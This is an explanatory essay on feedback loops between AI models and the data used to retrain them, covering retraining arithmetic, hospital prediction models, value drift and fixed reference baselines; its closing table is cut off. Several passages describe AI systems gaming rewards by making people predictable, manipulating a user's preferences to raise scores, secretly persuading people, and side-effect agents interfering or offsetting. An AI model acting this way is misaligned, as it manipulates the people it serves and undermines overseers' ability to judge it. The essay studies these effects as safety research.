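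Developers can prevent this with regularisation, which here means adding a penalty of δ times the square of each prediction to the training objective. Each round then multiplies the distance from the resting point by β / (1 + δ), so the distance always shrinks if δ is large enough. Hardt suggests δ = 2β as one safe choice. With β at 1.1, that cuts the distance to about a third every round, but it also makes the ratings far too low. A supplier with a signal of 80 ends up at 3.8 and one with a signal of 40 ends up at 1.9, though the better supplier still ranks first.

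Hardt counts this as good news because many people feared that feedback would amplify whatever a model started with. In this model, retraining eventually ranks items by quality instead of keeping early favourites on top, even if clicks on a platform are 90% due to where it displays an item and only 10% due to the item's quality.

An engineer may not have to wait 44 rounds either, because two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the resting point if α, β and the signal stay constant. The supplier's ratings went from 30 to 35 to 39.5, rising by 5 and then by 4.5. Dividing 4.5 by 5 gives β, which is 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 × 30 from 35 leaves the stable part, 8, and dividing that by 1 − 0.9 gives a resting point of 80.

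The result about rankings assumes that the model influences everyone equally. Hardt also works out the case where its influence varies, and in that case the order can change. Suppose two suppliers both have a stable part of 8, but one has little cash and depends heavily on prompt payment, so its β is 0.9, while the other's is 0.5. The first settles at 80 and the second at 16. Small firms probably depend more on being paid promptly, so this exception could matter a lot in the payments office.

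### What survives of the clerks' record

The same arithmetic that removes early errors also removes early wisdom. Suppose one firm starts with an assistant trained on careful clerks and another starts with one trained on careless clerks, and both retrain every year in the same market. With β at 0.9, 12% of the difference between the assistants remains after 20 rounds and 1% after 44. A reference that is refreshed this way ends up with no trace of the original people except what the stable signal carries. (When developers keep adding human-written text to a language model's training data, that text plays the part of the signal.)

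Some of what the clerks knew would survive retraining on fresh data. If badly run suppliers deliver late however the firm treats them, each new assistant can learn that again. But the clerks habitually chose to drive to a supplier's office over a suspicious letter, and once the assistants have stopped doing that, new market data won't contain examples of it.

Refreshing the reference also loosens any limit measured from it. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make an action up to ten times as likely as it is in the reference. If the firm then uses the assistant's decisions as the new reference, the next assistant can raise the probability tenfold again. By the third assistant, an action the clerks took once in 10,000 cases could occur once in ten, even though every assistant stayed within its limit.

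A stable signal is whatever the deployed model doesn't affect. That could include a prejudice shared by every customer in the market, so a stable signal isn't necessarily a good one. Similarly, a model's stability shows that the model and the world fit each other, but people may still object to the result, as the new suppliers who settled at 25% presumably would.

Finally, Hardt proves that even if the signal changes over time, the starting point stops mattering as long as β / (1 + δ) stays below some fixed number less than 1. If the signal follows a yearly cycle, the model settles into a cycle too. If the signal changes arbitrarily, there may be no single resting point. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, a signal that rises by one point a round leaves the ratings ten points behind, because each round of retraining passes on only a tenth of the new information.

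When the signal is moving, an engineer also can't estimate β from two updates, because it's unclear which changes the assistant caused. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment to separate those changes from the rest. The firm would treat invoices in some ranges of value as trustworthy and those in neighbouring ranges as suspect, whatever the assistant predicts, and swap the ranges every few weeks. If invoices become more common in whichever ranges the firm is trusting, its treatment is driving the change. On artificial data streams, the method raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs with no such effect. Its main drawback is that the firm must deliberately treat some invoices wrongly.

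### Hospital models that change their own evidence

Most of the detailed evidence on such loops comes from medicine, where models predict deaths and complications so that staff can act on the predictions. The main studies use real patient records and simulate how the model would change them.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling loop using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. In this simulation, when the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor believed it, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. The next version of the model trained on that death as though the prediction had been right.

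The researchers initially set the model to raise false alarms for 20% of survivors. When doctors always believed the model, the false alarm rate kept climbing over 50 updates, even though the researchers readjusted the alarm threshold each time. AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, hardly changed. This is much like Hardt's result, in which the ranking is preserved but the numbers are not. A stable ranking offers little reassurance about safety, because rules such as "phone if the risk of fraud is above 1%" depend on the numbers.

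Without a feedback loop, a model refitted every year beat one trained once on the earliest patients. It did worse when there was feedback, although the researchers scored it against outcomes that its own errors had altered. Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst policies with feedback, though it had been the best in an earlier study of the same hospital that didn't include feedback. Keeping the original training data slowed the rise in false alarms, as did doctors' scepticism of the model.

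A model that works well can also damage the data used to retrain it. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. Some correct warnings led to treatment that saved the patient. The records then showed patients who had every sign of danger but recovered, so the retrained model underestimated how dangerous those signs were.

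They set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag. When only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, a single retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, raising false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. That round was unusually bad, but specificity also fell on average across all rounds, from 0.60 to 0.48, or to 0.41 when half the correct warnings saved a life.

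Some of this loss came from added deaths, because the researchers also assumed that staff neglected patients the model had correctly called safe and that 1% of those patients died as a result. At the 5% setting, the added deaths could be about as numerous as the deaths averted.

One model's success can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted kidney injury, followed by a new model that predicted death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

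They tried recording whether staff had acted on a prediction and removing those patients from the training data, but neither method fully restored performance. Removing the patients also creates a new gap in the data, because a disproportionate number of them are among the sickest. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that, in the published version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining.

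These simulations show what could happen under chosen assumptions, not how often it happens. There are real cases of the underlying problem, though. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a well-known one in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than others. These patients had done better because doctors already treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that relied on the rating to treat them less would have put them in danger. In Scotland, family doctors can already see scores from a national model that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this as a practical problem for introducing the model's successor, because doctors may act on the old scores.

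Retraining does help when the model isn't causing the change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 on the six years that followed. Without retraining, its AUC averaged 0.875, and most of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892.

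A hospital can't easily tell from accuracy alone which situation it is in. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If staff give fluids and steroids and the pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it to correct the apparent error would weaken warnings that were working.

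Steady accuracy isn't reassuring either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) identifies which models stay accurate after deployment while making patients worse off. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients predicted to do badly, those patients will do badly and the predictions will look right. The paper also finds that a drop in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that the model is helping. An engineer who used accuracy to decide whether a reference was stale could therefore replace a good one and keep a harmful one.

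### Scoring better by making people predictable

In the cases discussed so far, models change their surroundings only as a side effect of being used. Training can also favour models because of the changes they cause. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by understanding its readers better, but also by driving away unpredictable readers or narrowing the interests of those who stay.

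Such a shift can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted. Krueger and colleagues focused on shifts that developers don't intend and have no reason to expect. For example, a developer might assume that a recommender trained only to predict the next click can't benefit from changing its readers, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden, and they tested whether ordinary changes in training could expose it.

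One test was a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point to the current score. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect. Cooperation would show that training had rewarded the agent for improving its own future circumstances.

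In a second test, the agent had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess was always zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round.

Simple learning algorithms mostly behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated in the game and often guessed too high in the prediction task. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate results, but selection between learners favoured those that had improved their surroundings.

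Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good situation that earlier cooperation had created, and its value estimates attributed the benefit to the current move.

A vendor does something similar to population-based training whenever it runs several versions of a payments assistant and keeps the ones with the best figures. If one version drives away suppliers with irregular invoices, its forecasts will improve and the vendor will be more likely to keep it, even if nobody intends this. The detector of unusual invoices would also stop raising alerts, because the suppliers who triggered them would be gone.

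Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. Population-based training with 20 learners made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also shifted readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The researchers had built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so the result can't be used to estimate their size on real platforms. It does show that a change in the training method can enlarge them while the score stays the same. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak models may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

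Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner makes its surroundings more predictable, the next one benefits instead. This brought the results of both tests back to nearly normal, although with ten learners and very frequent selection, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

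For payments, context swapping would mean moving assistants between firms so that none could benefit from having influenced its own suppliers' behavior. The method assumes that what happens in one copy of the environment doesn't affect the others, which isn't true of firms that share suppliers, banks and thieves. Also, if every assistant influences suppliers in the same way, each one will arrive at a firm that another has already made easier to predict.

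## What if human norms and preferences move with the AI?

In Hardt's arithmetic, fresh human data steadily pulls a model back toward people, but only if the people stay the same. If AI systems change what people want and approve of, each refresh updates the reference to match people whom earlier systems have already influenced. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) calls this performative target shift, where an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it.

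### Judgment in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai has argued that human values, like machine-learning models, may fail in situations unlike those that shaped them. On this view, people's values are a sensible guide only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and close to random around it. An AI system could move its users out of that range while trying to help them. It could give them power faster than they mature morally, offer them entertainment that part of their mind can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but very persuasive.

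This is a problem for any safety method that ends with asking a person. Suppose the payments assistant asks the firm's managers whether it may lend spare cash to suppliers' assistants for 90 seconds at a time. The managers have never thought about such loans, so their answer may depend on how the assistant words the question. Dai adds that an AI may not know how to ask for help without distorting the judgment it is asking for. An AI that is very careful to avoid this may get little done.

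Another participant asked how a person's values could be mistaken when they can only be checked against those same values. Dai had no formal answer, but pointed out that people already regard some values as more arbitrary than others. Few would defend a value they held only because a cosmic ray had hit their brain. Dai thinks random verdicts on very unfamiliar situations are closer to such a value than to one with a considered justification.

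Rohin Shah agreed that quick, intuitive judgments would probably go badly wrong outside current environments. He had more confidence in explicit reasoning, which has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai replied that reasoning may reach the right answer given enough time and friendly discussion, but can often be wrong in the short and medium run. Much of this disagreement is about speed, since people had centuries to reason their way into living in cities but may have only a few years to work out how to live in an economy full of software agents.

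Shah also passed on a point from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, that people's preferences are specific to the current equilibrium of society, in which everyone's habits fit everyone else's. Drivers prefer to keep right where other drivers do. The firm's managers may be content to pay small suppliers on day 60 because their competitors do the same and suppliers plan for it. If assistants across the industry began paying on day 10, the managers might start to find day 60 shabby without anyone persuading them.

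Elsewhere, Shah has suggested that AI systems could learn society's norms, which mostly concern what not to do, instead of everything people value. People do learn norms, so learning them is at least possible. A commenter asked whether a capable system would find a way around each prohibition. Shah said it was too early to tell, but thought this very likely if the norms never changed. Changing norms might work, but they would have to change as fast as the world did.

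### An assistant that remembers old values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models that race in a society where everyone has a personal AI assistant. V is a user's values, M is the assistant's model of them, and E, the "environment", is the set of values that would serve the user best under present conditions. The paper's simulations give values 60 dimensions, but a single dimension, such as how long the managers think it fair to keep a small supplier waiting, is enough to show how the model works.

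The assistant keeps a running average of its user's values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

The learning rate λ is the share of the distance to the user's current values that the assistant covers in each step. (In Hardt's equations, λ and α had other meanings.) The user's values change in several ways at once:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + noise

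The α term is the assistant's influence, which pulls users toward its model of them. The w term represents what users learn from experience. Social influence pulls each user toward the average of their neighbours, and the noise represents users trying things out.

Now leave out social influence and noise, and let the environment move by v every step. After a while the user and the assistant also move by v every step, each at a fixed distance behind. The assistant moves by λ × (V − M), so for this to equal v, it must trail its user by v/λ. The user moves by w × (E − V) minus the assistant's backward pull, which is α × v/λ. Setting this equal to v gives the user's lag:

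E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v at 0.01, w at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, the lag is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence and 0.5 if α is 0.2. If one unit is 20 days of waiting and each step is a month, the fair wait falls by one day every five months. The managers are 2 days behind without the assistant's influence and 10 days behind with it.

| Learning rate λ | Assistant's distance behind its user | User's lag, α = 0 | User's lag, α = 0.2 |
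|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

This agrees with the steady-state result, v × (α + λ) / (λ × w), that Tomašev and colleagues derive in continuous time. They also prove that the combined error of user and assistant always grows with α, so in this model any fixed level of influence adds to that error.

The assistant's distance behind its user doesn't depend on α. A developer who checks only how well the assistant matches its user will measure 0.20 in the top row whether the user is 0.1 or 0.5 behind the world. Users can't use the match to tell how far behind they are either. The paper assumes that people use an assistant less as the mismatch grows, and at its default setting, a mismatch of 0.20 leads them to use it about 82% of the time in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because people keep relying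 on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind.

### Shocks, and what "lock-in" means here

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in the environment. They shifted it by 0.8 units for 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, then counted the steps until average wellbeing returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and the times increased sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. They then compared two populations in a 150-step run with a larger jump of 1.5 units at step 30. Users recovered quickly when α was 0.1, but when it was 0.5 they stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants heavily.

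The paper calls this value lock-in, meaning that systems trained to match people's values hold those values in an earlier state. But its stability theorem shows that in the basic model the effects of any single shock eventually die away, so lock-in here can only mean slow recovery. Under the model's equations, with default settings and no noise, about 37% of the gap remains at the end of that run when α is 0.5, compared with 6% when α is 0.1. The strongly influenced population would need nearly 290 steps after the shock to close 90% of the gap. The model doesn't define the length of a step, so this recovery could take a few months or a whole generation.

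An extension of the model lets institutions follow the people in them. Suppose that at each step, laws and business practice close a tenth of the gap between them and the average citizen's values. With the earlier numbers, if the assistants have no influence, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures would produce. If α is 0.2, it changes at a sixth of that speed. The paper calls this double stagnation. Monitoring would probably miss it, because institutions would have slowed down along with users, leaving users only about 0.08 behind them.

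The result depends most on the assumption that the assistant learns only from its user's past. If the assistant tracked the environment perfectly, the same influence would reduce users' lag from 0.1 to about 0.03. A real assistant probably learns from both its user's past and the environment, since it also reads the news. It could also do harm by choosing which news its user sees. In another extension, if half of what users learn about the world is the assistant's picture of those users, the lag rises from 0.5 to 1.2.

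The lag also increases fivefold only if the environment keeps changing in one direction. If it moved at random in steps of the same size, much of the movement would cancel out, and the typical lag would be about 0.02 without the assistant's influence and 0.04 with it.

The model also defines the environment as right, so any resistance to change counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant anchored to its user's older values might then protect people. They propose reducing the assistant's influence and speeding up its learning whenever its user falls behind the environment. This has the same difficulty, because measuring how far behind the user is requires knowing what the user's values ought to be.

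### Can a chatbot change moral judgments?

The model assumes that α is above zero, and there is some evidence for this. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

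| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which the researchers infer that they hadn't noticed the persuasion.

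One weakness is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. Ratings of the control scenarios started near the middle, so they couldn't show how large that drift would be. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out. If they are right, a few minutes of conversation can affect moral ratings for at least two weeks. But the chatbot deliberately argued against people's views. The experiment didn't test what happens in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, where assistants pull people back toward views they used to hold.

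### Two weeks of kidney decisions

People's answers to moral questions also vary when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, including number of dependent children, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up twice in every session.

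On average, people changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explained little of the disagreement.

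They then trained models on one session's answers and tested them on later sessions. Accuracy declined most clearly for the 153 people with the least stable answers and decision models. For them, prediction errors grew significantly with time in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. The trend was weaker for everyone else. Models trained on individual answers were also wrong about this group more often overall, by 16 percentage points in one comparison with the most stable group.

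A developer who sees such a change has to decide whether to follow it. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier answers are better if they were getting tired of reading the kidney patient cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why people changed, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

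We can't learn much about change over years from a two-week study, because real change accumulates over time while noise stays constant. Suppose Ann always leans toward patient A but picks patient B one time in ten through inattention. Any two of her answers will differ 18% of the time, whether she gives them a day or a decade apart. Ben answers with perfect care, but his view has a 1% chance of flipping each week.

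| Time between two answers | Ann's answers differ | Ben's answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 18% | 2% |
| One year | 18% | 32% |
| Five years | 18% | 50% |

After two weeks, Ann's values seem less stable than Ben's. After five years, the developer can't infer Ben's current answer from his original one, while Ann's original answer is still as informative as it was at the start. The 6–20% figure could come from a population of people like Ann, or from one that also includes a few people like Ben. Repeating scenarios within a session helps to measure the noise, but measuring slow change requires a long study. Little about kidneys, hospitals or the economy changed in those two weeks, so the study also couldn't test how people revise their views when circumstances change.

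Longer-run evidence does show values changing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews surveys in which values differ between generations, apparently because people who grow up in secure conditions care about different things from people who grow up poor. It also covers changes over a lifetime, such as older people putting more weight on close relationships. On this evidence, much of a society's change comes from new people replacing old ones, which the model of Tomašev and colleagues leaves out by keeping its population fixed. The evidence also suggests that values have mostly changed over decades, which is slow compared with the yearly replacement of a payments assistant. Whether AI will speed this up is unknown.

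### When everyone consults the same adviser

A personal assistant reflects one user's past, but a model that learns from all its users could reflect their opinions back to the whole group. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this may eventually fix a population in false beliefs. Suppose a manager guesses that 3 in 100 new suppliers will fail to deliver, and tells the assistant. The assistant combines this with other managers' guesses and reports a figure of about 3 in 100. That figure includes the manager's own guess, but the manager takes it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. Once the manager tells the assistant so, everyone has counted the same guess twice.

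Qiu and colleagues prove that the group as a whole can't converge on the truth in their model if

(number of users) × (the AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

Trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough to cross the threshold. Below the threshold, each repetition adds less confidence than the one before, so new observations eventually correct the group. Above it, repeated confidence grows exponentially while observations arrive at a steady rate, so the group's early beliefs outweigh later evidence.

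The proof assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting and that trust stays the same as the group grows. The paper questions the second assumption, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. People also check facts, and AI systems have sources of information other than their users.

They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an expert they all consulted. The expert's views came entirely from the group. On all four topics, taken from an online debating forum, opinions started spread out and ended up clustered near one extreme. Because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and the same model wrote every part, the simulation illustrates the mechanism but is poor evidence about real people.

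Their evidence from real users is more interesting, but mixed. The researchers measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users typed, using about 838,000 conversations over a year on a site that gave access to OpenAI's models. This variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after such switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and aren't certain why the drops happened. People may bring different tasks to a new model, and what they type into a chatbot isn't a direct measure of their beliefs.

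A population's values could also shift without anyone changing their mind. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who can act through a "moral" AI that never cheats or through an unrestricted one. Some are willing to cooperate if others will, but there are too few of them to risk it without AI. The moral AI lets them commit to cooperating, and cooperation begins. Selfish people can then exploit the cooperators and earn more than them, and the model assumes that types who earn more become more common. The cooperative type dwindles until nobody wants the moral AI. Meanwhile, a reference drawn from business records would show more cooperation than before, even as fewer people were disposed to cooperate. The result is purely theoretical, and it changes if people can refuse to deal with users of unrestricted AI. In that case, one possible outcome is that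 everyone adopts the moral AI and the cooperative type stops declining.

### Whose preferences count?

Even perfect knowledge of how an AI system changes someone wouldn't settle what the system should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score the first at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would score each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives in each round would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because over three rounds it would get −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with zero for leaving him alone.

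The same incentive rewarded simulated news recommenders for changing their readers. The obvious remedy is to use only Bob's original preferences, which works if the system starts serving him before he believes in conspiracy theories. If it starts afterwards, his "original" preference is for more of them. The system will then keep supplying them, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive it. Asking him again every year may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for the same thing.

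A system that acts on someone's original preferences can also change the person. In another example from the paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves the preferences Derek had at the start will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

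| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The same, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may hold people to old views, or make them miserable pursuing old ambitions |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help anyone do better than that |
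| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | The AI may have almost nothing it can do |
| The person at the very next step only | The system is less capable and can still profit from clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as with no AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

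Developers already make this choice, usually without saying so. The paper likens standard chatbot training on human ratings to using the person at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Reference distributions involve the same choice. Developers who copy a base policy from people once and then freeze it are deferring to those people as they were at the time, but refreshing it every year means deferring to people who have spent that year with the system.

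Suppose the payments assistant has been paying small suppliers on day 10, and the managers, who used to consider day 60 normal, are now ashamed of paying that late. Suppliers are paid on day 60 in the frozen reference and on day 10 in the refreshed one. Neither record shows whether the managers learned something about their suppliers' difficulties or just got used to what the software did. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of the best behaviour will work in every such case, though they point out that people often help one another acceptably without one.

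The last answer in the table would at least let the assistant do part of its job. It could catch forged invoices, because both the earlier and the later managers want that. It would have to leave the payment date at day 60, because the earlier managers would object to losing 50 days' use of the firm's cash.

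## Can a fixed reference be chosen that does not go stale?

A reference that developers refresh every year includes whatever AI has done to people and markets in that year. There are four candidates for a reference that needs no refreshing: a record from before AI, a baseline for side effects, people's views as they would be without AI, and a set of principles. Each avoids some of the problems with refreshing, but none can guide an AI system in a changed world without new judgments about that world.

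Traffic is a harder test than payments because nearly everyone in a city depends on it. Suppose a city uses an AI manager to set signals, speed limits and tolls and to suggest routes. In 2021, people drove almost every vehicle. In this scenario, software now drives nine in ten, mostly in fleets owned by a few companies, and each fleet plans its routes with its own AI system. The manager is rewarded for short journeys, but residents also want quiet nights, ambulances that get through, children who can walk to school and many other things that nobody has listed.

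### A record from before AI

The city could freeze everything it has from 2021 as its reference, including signal timings, vehicle counts, accident reports, complaints and the local newspaper. No AI system can change this record, so limits measured from it can't loosen with each update, as they would if the payments firm kept taking its assistant's decisions as the new reference. The record also includes wishes that nobody would think to specify, such as keeping lorries away from schools, because residents wrote to the council whenever a diversion sent lorries past one.

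To get a language model of that period, it is safer to train one only on text from before the cutoff than to tell a current model to act as if the year were 2021. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, if a current model is asked how long people should wait at a crossing, its answer might not mention driverless fleets but still depend on vehicles braking instantly.

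Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models of Polish from before 1918, lists many of the others. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. TiMaGPT has twelve versions, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, though each is only the size of the smallest GPT-2. Their developers wanted to test forecasts with models that could not have read about later events, but a 2021 version is also a model of how people wrote before ChatGPT.

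Some larger models are trained on much older text, partly for legal reasons. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text meant to date from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with about half as many parameters on 54 billion tokens. Zittrain (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, presents an archive of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library. Avoiding AI text would require going back only to 2022, but much of the text that developers can freely use is around a century old.

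Later facts can still get into an old archive. Talkie could name the US president of 1936 and list several laws of the period because the filters had missed some later text. AI transcription can also add later facts. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, talkie's developers used conventional scanning software instead of modern image-reading models, which can insert present-day facts into historical pages.

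A frozen record also preserves attitudes that people have since rejected. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, calls talkie exclusionary, racist and sexist in its headline and reports that three researchers found serious distortions in the model. A record from 2021 would be much less extreme. But if the city of 2021 sent most of its lorries through its poorest district, a manager that stayed close to the record would keep sending them there.

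The more basic failure is that the same traffic can come to mean something else. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use a street with no pedestrian signal, and crossing it takes 7 seconds. The average gap between vehicles is 6 seconds. When people drove, vehicles arrived more or less at random, so about 31% of the gaps were longer than 7 seconds, which gave people on foot a chance to cross roughly every 19 seconds. The fleets space their vehicles evenly, one every 6 seconds, because that saves energy. The street still carries 600 vehicles an hour, but no gap is long enough. (People might step out anyway and trust the vehicles to brake, but the 2021 record contains nothing about that habit either.)

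In the frozen record, the street worked well without a signal, so the base policy does not give it one. As with the cloned voices, an imitator that asks for help when unsure would not ask here, because it would not be unsure.

A 2021 archive contains many predictions about driverless cars but lacks accounts of living with them, such as complaints from people kept awake by empty cars circling the block to avoid parking fees. A model can sometimes extend old knowledge to new things. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language that appeared six decades later, and the models wrote some correct programs, all of them single lines or small edits to the examples. In the best case, the model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. New kinds of traffic will usually require a model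 to extend its knowledge further than this.

### A baseline for side effects

A side-effect baseline needs no archive of human behaviour. The designer subtracts a penalty for departures from a baseline state of the world:

total score = task score − weight × deviation from the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulations where an agent moves from square to square. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

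Their main measure of deviation was relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, it measures how much harder that state is to reach now than it would be from the baseline, then averages these losses. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

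The starting-state baseline failed in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish toward a hungry person who would eat it at the end of the belt. The agent's only task was to reach a certain square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it touched the sushi. Eating is irreversible, so the meal would have counted as a deviation from the starting state, and the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, the agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The agent left the dish alone under the other two baselines, because the person also eats the sushi in the worlds they use for comparison.

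The inaction baseline failed on a different belt, which carried a vase that would break at the end. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off. Because the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Most versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break, a behaviour called offsetting. Versions that penalised only irreversible losses had no penalty to offset, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

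The stepwise baseline avoided both failures. It penalizes each action once, when the agent is rewarded for it, so undoing the action later does not cancel the penalty. To catch actions that cause harm later, such as putting a vase onto the belt, it compares two predicted futures, one following the agent's action and one following inaction.

In both gridworlds, the belt was the only other source of change, and the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The city has three fleets whose AI systems respond to the manager and to one another.

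| Baseline | What the manager compares the city with | Effect when other AI systems keep changing the city |
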